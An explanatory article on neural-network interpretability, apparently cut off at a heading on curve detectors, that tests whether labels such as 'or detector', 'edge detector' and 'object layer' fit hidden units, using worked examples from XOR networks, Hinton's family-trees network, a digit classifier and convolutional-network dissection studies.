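# What hidden layers in neural networks compute, and whether their functional labels are accurate

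## Layers, hidden units and the names given to them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last layer produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, example by example, until the answers are good enough.

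People usually describe hidden layers by function, calling one layer an "edge detector", another a "syntax layer", and some stretch of a large language model the place "where facts are stored". These names are functional labels, which describe what a layer, a unit or some larger part of the network does. Training doesn't use these labels, so their accuracy is an empirical question. Even a network with only two hidden units can perform its task perfectly while the usual name for one of them is wrong.

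### What one layer computes

A unit takes a list of numbers x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the total z through a fixed function g, called the nonlinearity or activation function:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

a = g(z)

The result a is the unit's activation. The bias acts as a threshold of the opposite sign. With a bias of −1, for example, the weighted sum must exceed 1 for the total to be positive. One traditional choice for g is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A more common choice now is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

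The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into 0.70. A ReLU would output 0.87 unchanged.

A layer is a set of such units working side by side on the same input. Stacking their weights as the rows of a matrix W, and their biases as a vector b, gives the formula for the whole layer:

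h = g(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and h is the list of activations, one for each unit. The next layer takes h as its input and applies the same formula with its own weights and biases.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that popularised the standard training method, defined hidden units as those whose states "are not specified by the task". A task here is a list of inputs with the desired state of the output units for each, so the training data leave the states of the hidden units open. Older networks called perceptrons also had "feature analysers" between input and output, but Rumelhart and his co-authors did not count these as true hidden units because people had fixed the connections into them by hand.

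Their training method, back-propagation, makes it plain how little guidance a hidden unit gets. It starts from the total error, half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

It then works backwards from the output to compute how much a small change in each weight would change E, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. For a hidden unit, the calculation adds up the unit's effects on all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Training shapes the unit only through this sum. The sum has no term for edges, grammar or facts, so training would equally keep a unit that lowered the error in a way nobody has a word for.

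A network without hidden units has nothing to label. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), a book chapter by the same three authors, points out that such networks have no internal representation and must use whatever coding the outside world provides.

Hidden layers also need the nonlinearity. Suppose that two layers only multiply and add. The first gives W1·x + b1, and the second turns that into

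W2·(W1·x + b1) + b2 = (W2·W1)·x + (W2·b1 + b2)

The right-hand side is one matrix times x plus one vector, which is a single layer. As Jurafsky and Martin note, the same step works for any number of layers, so a hundred layers without a nonlinearity can compute no more than one layer can.

### Exclusive-or with two hidden units

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are sixteen such functions, and *The XOR Problem*, a course chapter, counts fourteen for which a single straight line can separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. The two exceptions are exclusive-or and its complement.

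As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x1 is 0 and fall when x1 is 1. A purely linear model has a single fixed weight on x2, so it cannot do both. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, shows that the best linear fit by least squares outputs 0.5 for every input.

The same chapter gives a solution with one hidden layer of two ReLU units:

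h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Both hidden units sum the inputs with weights of 1 and differ only in their biases, 0 and −1. The first five columns of the table give the network's values for all four input combinations. The last two show what would happen if h1 were a genuine "or" signal, equal to 1 whenever at least one input is active.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | "or" signal | y with the "or" signal in place of h1 |
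|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The ReLUs change the output for only one of the four inputs. Without them, the formulas reduce to y = 2 − (x1 + x2), which gives 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the output for (0,0) is wrong. Restoring the ReLUs corrects it by changing h2 at (0,0) from −1 to 0, and every other hidden value stays the same.

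The obvious labels for h1 and h2 are "or" and "and", with the output subtracting h2 from h1. Teachers explain exclusive-or this way. In *Deep Learning Handout* (Osterrieder, 2026), for example, the first hidden neuron fires when either input is active, the second fires when both are, and the output combines them as "first and not second". This description is exact for units that can only be on or off.

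In the ReLU network, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it counts the active inputs, and calling it an "or" detector is wrong. At (1,1), h2 contributes −2 to the output through its weight of −2, and h1 contributes 2, so the output is 0. An "or" detector would contribute only 1, and the output would be −1.

A small change to the output unit reverses part of this conclusion. Jurafsky and Martin use the same weights but make the output a ReLU as well. The substitution still produces a total of −1, but the output ReLU turns this into 0, the correct answer. h1 still counts, but the difference between 1 and 2 no longer affects the output. Whether "or detector" is a fair name for h1's role therefore depends on what comes after h1.

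Under the strict 1986 usage, the two middle units are not hidden, because their weights in the textbook were chosen by hand. The textbook also warns that training would usually not find such clean whole numbers. A network trained on exclusive-or can fit many descriptions at once, which makes its units even harder to name.

### The transformer

Most of the labels disputed in recent years belong to transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the network adds information about the token's position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks that share the same design but each have their own weights. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky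 and Martin, 2025) gives 12 to 96 blocks as a typical range, with more in some recent models.

Attention, one of the two sublayers in each block, brings in information from other positions. It has many heads working in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head at the word "it" might put large weights on "chicken" and "road", either of which "it" could refer to.

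The feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), is a network with one hidden layer, like the exclusive-or network but larger. It multiplies its input by a matrix, adds biases, applies a nonlinearity, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds biases again. In the original transformer, it had 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units, and 512 outputs. The MLP processes each position separately, and attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions.

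Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If x is the vector that enters a block, and one leaves aside a rescaling step before each sublayer, then

x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + MLP output

This running total at each position is called the residual stream. Every part adds to the same total, so information that block 3 adds can still be there at block 20 unless a later part cancels it. Finding information at block 20 is therefore poor evidence that block 20 computed it.

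After the last layer, a matrix multiplies the final vector to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, which is the only training target for the whole stack.

In a transformer, "layer" can mean several things. Researchers who write about layer 8 generally mean the eighth block, including its attention heads, its MLP and the residual stream at its output. The MLP also has its own hidden layer. A label such as "layer 8 handles syntax" could refer to any of these, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

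### Where the names come from

Some labels are based on a layer's position in the network. Jurafsky and Martin write that the residual stream represents the current token in the earlier blocks and usually represents the following token in the highest blocks. Both claims are reasonable, because the stream starts as the current token's vector and training pushes it to end as a good basis for predicting the next token. This reasoning doesn't apply to the middle blocks, which have most of the interesting labels.

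Other names reflect what a designer intended. "Query", "key" and "value" are accurate as long as they refer only to places in a formula, since the head does compare the query vector with the keys. Jurafsky and Martin explain the use of many attention heads with the intuition that different heads might attend to the context for different purposes, perhaps to pick out different linguistic relationships. This is a sensible reason to build a network with many heads, but it doesn't establish what a particular head does after training.

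Many other names come from analogy. Units are called "neurons" because the idea goes back to a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. Rumelhart and colleagues borrowed "receptive fields" from the study of the senses to describe a picture of the weights into their hidden units. They put the term in quotation marks, which writers tend to drop as a term spreads, and stated in the same paper that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

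Older software is the other major source of names. Wollowski's university slides, *Transformers* (2024), introduce attention as "database retrieval". The terms "query" and "key" suggest the comparison, and it helps beginners. But it can mislead if taken literally, because a database lookup returns only the records that match, whereas an attention head returns a weighted average of the values at every position it can attend to, with at least a small weight on each.

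The best-supported labels come from inspecting a network after training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to recognise whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, they worked out the network's solution from its weights. Inputs in mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled to 0, and negative biases kept both hidden units off. Any other pattern switched on one of the two, which suppressed the output.

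The label "asymmetry detector" fits these two units as a pair better than it fits either one alone. They have the same weights with the signs reversed, so each responds to the asymmetrical patterns that the other misses. Of the 64 patterns, 56 are asymmetrical, and reversing a pattern left to right flips the sign of the sum, so each unit responds to 28. Someone who knows every weight in a network can therefore still apply a label to the wrong part of it.

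Researchers were giving parts of programs overly generous names before trained networks of this kind existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized his own field for, among other things, "wishful mnemonics", his term for names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" for pieces of a program. Paine (2009), in a post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the paper as a complaint that hacker culture and a taste for weird ideas had together crippled the field's self-discipline. The web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's passage on these names as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quoted it in her essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, begging the question, and "may mislead a lot of people,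 most prominently himself." He suggests calling the loop "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

McDermott's advice suits neural networks even better than the programs it was meant for. His programmer had at least written the loop, so its name recorded an intention, but a trained hidden unit often has no intention behind it. A unit also already has a number and a layer, so a neutral name like "h1" is available and works as well as "G0034". If the two exclusive-or units had kept such names until somebody listed their values, whoever labeled them would have compared "or detector" with "counter" from the start and chosen "counter".

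### Three claims that a label can make

People use one label for several claims that need different evidence. Someone who calls a layer a "syntax layer" may mean that the grammar of a sentence can be worked out from the layer's activations, that the network relies on that information, or that this layer alone handles grammar.

| Claim | Its content | The kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
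| Presence | Some information can be read from the activations | Probing: train a small classifier, a probe, to predict the property from the activations |
| Use | The network relies on that information to produce its output | Ablation (remove or blank the part and measure what changes) or activation patching (copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the output follows) |
| Specificity | This part does the named job, does little else, and other parts do not do it | The same interventions on other parts and other tasks, for comparison |

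The exclusive-or network is small enough to test all of this by hand, starting with presence. A threshold of 0.5 on h1 separates the input pairs with at least one active input from the pair with none, so "or" is present in h1. A threshold of 1.5 separates the pair with both inputs active from the other three, so "and" is present in h1 too, although nobody would call h1 the "and" unit. Presence is therefore easy to establish, and one activation can support several labels at once.

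Setting h1 to 0 tests whether the network uses it. The outputs become 0, 0, 0 and −2, which are wrong for the three inputs with something active. This shows that the network needs h1, but not which name is right, because removing either an "or" detector or a counter would cause errors on the same three inputs. Activation patching can distinguish the two by copying the value of h1 from a run on (0,1), where it is 1, into a run on (1,1). If the output depended only on the "or" signal in h1, the copy would change nothing, because "or" is true of both inputs. With the linear output, the answer moves from 0 to −1. With the ReLU output in Jurafsky and Martin's version, it stays at 0. The count is present in both networks, but only the one with the linear output uses the difference between one active input and two.

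Specificity is harder to establish, even here. Blanking h2 changes the output only for (1,1), which supports the label "and detector". But blanking h1 also spoils the answer for (1,1), and h1 already carries the information that both inputs are active. The contribution of h2 is a correction of the right size when the input is (1,1). Blanking only h2 would therefore give the false impression that it alone was responsible for the answer to (1,1).

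## Two small networks whose weights can be read: family trees and handwritten digits

The exclusive-or network is small enough that one can check its labels by listing every activation. In somewhat larger networks, one can still check labels by eye, by drawing a unit's incoming weights as a picture to see what the unit responds to. Several labels found this way are largely accurate in a 1986 network that answers questions about two families. But the labels predicted before training for a handwritten-digit classifier in a popular introductory lesson were wrong.

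### Two families in one network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton trained a network on the two family trees below. Rumelhart and colleagues presented the same experiment more briefly in their back-propagation paper. An equals sign joins a married couple.

| Generation | English family | Italian family |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher = Penelope, Andrew = Christine | Roberto = Maria, Pierro = Francesca |
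| Middle | Margaret = Arthur, Victoria = James, Jennifer = Charles | Gina = Emilio, Lucia = Marco, Angela = Tomaso |
| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | Alfonso, Sophia |

Arthur and Victoria are the children of Christopher and Penelope, and James and Jennifer are the children of Andrew and Christine. Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. The Italian tree has the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the other family (Colin's is Alfonso).

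Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network receives the first two and has to supply the third. The trees use twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece). They contain 104 such facts, 52 in each, if a question with two right answers, such as who Colin's aunts are, counts once.

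The network has 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship, and exactly one unit in each group is on. This coding contains no information about which people are similar. The input for Colin differs from the input for his sister Charlotte as much as from the input for Maria. The person inputs feed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed a separate group of six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

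Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four for testing. He counted a test answer as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. He did this twice from different random starting weights, and one network got all four test facts right while the other got three. Simple correlations between inputs and outputs could not have produced these scores. They would have favored wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one.

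Hinton then looked at the weights into the six hidden units for the first person. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Most units other than unit 1 do not encode nationality, so each person's pattern of activations is very similar to that of their counterpart in the other family tree. Hinton did not label units 3, 4 and 5.

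### Why the units encode these properties

The narrow hidden layer is part of the explanation, because everything the later layers receive about the first person has to pass through its six units. But the bottleneck alone doesn't require a unit for nationality or generation. Six units that are either on or off can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people a different arbitrary code.

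Hinton uses the term "micro-inference" for a rule that derives a feature of the answer from features of the question. In his example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must be old too. Because the task is regular, a rule like this covers many facts, so a unit that implements it makes better use of limited capacity than a unit for one fact. The rule only works if some earlier unit signals that the first person is old.

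The rule for nationality is even broader. The answer always has the same nationality as the first person, because nobody has a relative in the other family. Generation also follows rules. A father is one generation up, a husband is in the same generation, and a niece is one generation down. These rules are the same in both families, so units that ignore nationality can work for both.

None of the six units encodes the first person's sex, though someone guessing labels from what matters in family life would have expected one to. Hinton also found this surprising at first. He suggests it is probably because all twelve relationship words already fix the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relationship units only predicts the answer's sex. If the list had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have been useful, and Hinton would have expected more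 pressure to encode it.

Networks other than Hinton's have also developed shared codes of this kind. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland cite earlier research in which networks trained on several analogous tasks often developed representations that reflect the analogy.

### How much the weights establish

Reading weights is unusually conclusive in this network because only one person input is on at a time. For person i, the total that reaches a hidden unit is just

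z = w_i + b

The 24 weights into a unit, together with its bias, therefore determine its response to every person it can receive as input. This establishes the presence claim for nationality, generation and branch without a probe. To avoid arguing about whether a unit really means "old", Hinton also suggests listing the people for whom it is active, which gives an exact description that the name only summarizes.

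Hinton used weight decay, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that the size of a weight would also indicate whether the network used it. Over 1,500 updates, a weight that received no other changes would fall to 0.998^1500, or about 5% of its starting value. A weight can stay large only if it helps to lower the error. The test answers give some support to the idea that the network relied on a shared code plus a nationality signal. In all four cases, the output for the right person's counterpart in the other family also rose slightly, a near-mistake that such a network would be expected to make. A more direct test would be to set unit 1 to a neutral value and see whether the network confused the two families' answers.

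The evidence for specificity is weaker, and weight decay is one reason. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when two units share a job:

(w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2 < w²

Hinton noticed that two units in the family trees network sometimes developed very similar weights, so unit 1 can be a good nationality detector without being the only one.

### The digit classifier

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* (2017), a lesson from a mathematics video channel, introduces neural networks with a classifier for handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel sets one input. There are two hidden layers of 16 units and 10 outputs, one per digit. Every unit connects to all the units in the layer before it, an arrangement known as fully connected. Counting one weight per connection and one bias per unit gives:

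- pixels to first hidden layer: 784 × 16 + 16 = 12,560
- first to second hidden layer: 16 × 16 + 16 = 272
- second hidden layer to outputs: 16 × 10 + 10 = 170

The total is 13,002 parameters.

The lesson offers a prediction about the hidden layers before any training. Units in the first might respond to short edges, and units in the second might combine these into loops and long lines, which the outputs might combine into digits. 3Blue1Brown presents this as a hope and adds that whether the network really works this way is a separate question.

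The prediction is easy to check for the first hidden layer, since the 784 weights into each unit can be displayed as a 28 × 28 picture. An edge detector would have positive weights along a short line, negative weights on either side of it, and weights near 0 everywhere else. Without the negative weights, the unit would respond just as strongly to a large bright blob.

A later 3Blue1Brown lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, reports that the trained network classified about 96% of new images correctly, but the weight pictures looked almost random, with some loose, blobby patterns and no small edges. Because the prediction and the result are in separate lessons, people can easily come across the prediction alone. For instance, a University of Washington course page, *neural networks*, has students watch the beginning of the introductory video.

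The first-layer weights probably look random partly because the training images have no effect on some of them. The gradient for each weight is an error signal multiplied by the pixel's value, so it is always zero if the pixel is black in every training image. Many pixels near the corners are always black because the digits sit in the centre of the image. Their weights stay at their random starting values unless something like Hinton's weight decay shrinks them.

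3Blue1Brown also gave the network an image of random noise, and it classified the noise as a 5 with high confidence. The training images were all clean, centred digits, and nothing in the training rewarded uncertainty about anything else. Noise also turns on the corner pixels, whose untrained weights then add arbitrary amounts to the hidden units' totals. The failure is weak evidence for or against the edge label, because a network with perfect edge detectors could make the same mistake if its training had never rewarded keeping all ten outputs low.

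The weight pictures are much better evidence, but only about single units in the first hidden layer. A probe might still recover the position of an edge from all 16 activations together. The second hidden layer is harder to read because its weights multiply the activations of first-layer units, whose weight pictures look like blobs, rather than pixels. Without edge detectors in the first layer, the second layer's units can't assemble loops from edges as predicted, but some could still respond to loops.

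Current language models have a similar limit when they read weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of networks they had trained to play three new games on a 10 × 10 board. Astra could work out where things were on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first-layer weights, but it mostly missed the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand on a mole and choose "do nothing" to whack it.

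### Why nothing favoured edges

An edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels, and a fully connected network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Suppose that someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way and shuffles the starting weights to match. With P for the shuffle, each first-layer unit computes the same total as before:

(Pw)·(Px) = w·x

The outputs and errors are then the same too, and each weight update is a shuffled copy of the original update, so the two networks stay equivalent throughout training. Independent random starting weights are just as likely in one order as in another, so training on scrambled images works as well, on average, as training on normal ones. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves a more general version. With standard gradient descent from normally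 distributed starting weights, the result holds for any rotation of the input space, and with adaptive methods such as Adam it holds for shuffles.

This symmetry doesn't rule out local detectors, because the images themselves can still favour them. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to tell apart two kinds of artificial 28 × 28 image, which differed in how far the correlations between pixels extended. When the images had sharp edges, about half the units ended up with large weights only in one small region. The other half had wave-like patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the training on blurry images with the same pairwise correlations, and no local units appeared. They measured how concentrated a unit's weights were with the inverse participation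 ratio:

IPR = Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal in size. It rose during training for the local units and stayed near zero for every unit trained on the blurry images. An edge detector needs local weights, but other kinds of units can have them too.

Designers can also build the preference in. Local connections limit each unit to a small patch of the image, and shared weights make units at different positions use the same pattern of weights. Convolutional networks have both, and their first layers do learn edge-like filters. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the effects of the two constraints in a shallow network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The fully connected version reached 78.63% accuracy. Local connections raised this to 85.86%, and adding shared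 weights raised it only slightly more, to 87.05%.

Sparsity can produce local weights without built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Neyshabur trained a fully connected network with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and the remaining connections were local. The method's accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, so it must have learned from the data which pixels are neighbours. Sparse activity, where few units are on at once, can have a similar effect. Ingrosso and Goldt credit Olshausen and Field with showing that maximising the sparsity of activity on unlabelled images was enough to produce local receptive fields like those in the primary visual cortex.

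The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, also affects how readable the weights are. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two digit classifiers that connect the pixels to ten outputs with no hidden layer. One used the standard cross-entropy loss and reached 92.50% accuracy, and the other used harmonic loss and reached 92.49%. Only the harmonic loss classifier had weights that looked like digits, with values near zero for most of the outer pixels.

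3Blue1Brown's result is a counterexample to the idea that any layered network trained on images will learn edges first. It comes from one small network, so it can't show how often fully connected networks fail to learn them. Sixteen units were also too few for a full set of edge detectors. If each unit covered its own 7 × 7 patch of the image, the layer could detect only one edge direction per patch. The result is also not evidence against edge labels in convolutional networks, which work under different constraints.

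3Blue1Brown's introductory lesson also asks viewers to imagine setting all the weights by hand, so that one layer picks up edges and the next picks up larger patterns. Goworek and colleagues had Astra do something close to this for a slightly larger network, with 32 units in each hidden layer. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, with no access to the images and no way to test the result. It gave the first layer detectors for strokes, bars, loop interiors and regions of ink, and used the second layer to match these against several variants of each digit. Over three attempts, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A network of the same size trained in the ordinary way reached 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%. Given Astra's constraints, the low score doesn't show that stroke detectors are a bad basis for recognising digits.

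## Image-recognition networks: edges, then parts, then objects

According to the best-known account of hidden layers, the early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges, the middle layers combine edges into parts, and the late layers combine parts into objects. The prediction that failed for the digit classifier comes from this account. Introductory courses often illustrate it with faces, where edges make up eyes and noses, and these make up a face. *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (Olah, 2018), a post on Google's blog, gives a longer sequence of edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Writers still repeat the account as background. A table in *Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models* (Kabgere, 2025) assigns edge detection to the first two layers, shape motifs and parts to the middle layers, and categories to a fully connected layer at the end.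 Kabgere's experiment compares how people and a network label ten small photographs, so it doesn't test whether the table is accurate.

Most of the evidence for the account comes from convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks applies the same weights, called its filter, across positions in its input, so it outputs a map of activations rather than a single number. Most of the networks below were trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, or on Places, which contains photographs of scenes.

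### Projecting activations back to pixels

In convolutional networks, many pictures of weights like the ones 3Blue1Brown drew do show edges, and others show patches of colour. Such pictures help little with layers above the first, because the weights in those layers don't apply to pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to look at the higher layers of an eight-layer network that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They ran a photograph through the network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked backwards to the pixels. Each layer on the way down takes three steps:

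- Unpooling. On the way up, the network keeps only the largest value in each small region. The procedure puts values back where those maxima were.
- Rectifying. Negative values become 0.
- Filtering. The procedure applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that producing this image is largely equivalent to computing a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the activation. Each image therefore explains only one activation on one photograph, and giving the unit a general name requires comparing several images.

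Zeiler and Fergus compared the nine strongest activations for each of a random selection of units. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. This roughly matches the textbook sequence. But the top photographs for one layer-5 unit had little in common, and projecting its activations back to pixels showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

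They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's classification changed. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 unit responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The feature that activates a late unit most strongly can therefore differ from the features the network uses to classify the image.

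The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* says a major limitation of work like this is that the interpretation is subjective and usually rests on what the researchers see in the pictures.

### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used paid online workers to label units in two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups that ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers kept the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the name, which were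 around 60% of the units in each layer.

Simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers of both networks, and objects and scenes in the later ones. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on objects, although its training labels did not include objects. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so detecting a bed helps the network recognise a bedroom. The number of units that detected each kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but at only 0.54 with how often it appeared in photographs.

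Two other results make "object layer" a loose name for the last convolutional layer. Of its 256 units in the scene network, 115 did not detect objects. The architecture also allowed each unit to draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but when the researchers covered small squares of each image in turn, the area that affected a unit's activation was about 72 pixels wide on average. An area that size covers only part of an object that fills most of a photograph.

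### Scoring units against a list of concepts

Workers can't inspect every unit in a large network, and the top 60 images reveal little about a unit's weaker responses. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a score. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. The positions above that level form a mask M, and the positions that show a concept form a mask L. The score is the overlap of the two, summed over the dataset:

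IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit gets the name of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, since if M and L covered equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each would give a score of 0.04. But M covers only 0.5% of all positions by design, which limits the score for common concepts. If a concept covered 5% of positions, a unit that was active nowhere else would score only 0.005/0.05 = 0.1.

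In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the work and categorized the units that human raters could interpret in AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
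| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The features generally progress from simple to complex, but parts are not the largest group in any layer, and objects are already the largest in layer 3. VGG-16, a deeper network, comes a little closer to the textbook sequence. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that units two layers before its last convolutional layer matched 25 kinds of part, the most of any layer, and 28 kinds of object. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 22 kinds of part and 51 kinds of object.

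Network Dissection can't establish whether early layers detect edges, because its list of concepts has no category for them. It can only label an edge detector in layer 1 as a colour or texture. Raters accepted the automatic labels for 37% of the interpretable units in layer 1, compared with 71% in layer 5. The list also has 584 objects and only 234 parts, which gives a unit more chances to match an object than a part.

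### Rotating the units away

Names for single units would mean little if any random mixture of units looked just as meaningful, as some earlier research had suggested. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If f(x) is the list of their activations, a random rotation Q turns it into a new list in which every entry mixes all the old ones:

r = Q·f(x)

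No information is lost, since the next layers, g, can undo the rotation and give the same output as before:

g(Qᵀ·r) = g(f(x))

But the rotated list matched 80% fewer concepts. The units are therefore special directions in this layer, and naming them makes more sense than naming arbitrary mixtures of them. The ReLU may be part of the reason, because it acts on each unit separately and so treats the units' directions differently from all others. The test also shows that a network can have far fewer nameable units and be just as accurate.

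In the extended study, the top images for a rotated unit could look highly consistent for concepts such as heads, even though the unit scored lower over the whole dataset than the original unit. Someone who looked only at the top nine or top 60 images could have named the rotated unit with confidence and missed its lower score.

### Removing units

An overlap score supports only the claim that a concept is present in a unit's activity. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network uses such units. They trained VGG-16 to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then set units in its last convolutional layer to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged.

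The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four, out of 512, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, but cut accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. The pattern was similar for the other scenes.

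These results show that the network relies on a few units for each scene. They are weaker evidence for the units' names because, as with exclusive-or, removing a unit would harm performance whether it detects snow or, say, any bright, even surface. Bau and colleagues tested one name more directly, using a unit that had matched "airplane" with a score of 0.09. They used its peak activation to pick out aeroplanes among ImageNet photographs the network had never seen, and it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy. This makes "airplane detector" a good but inexact name for a unit that nobody trained to detect aeroplanes.

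### Curve detectors

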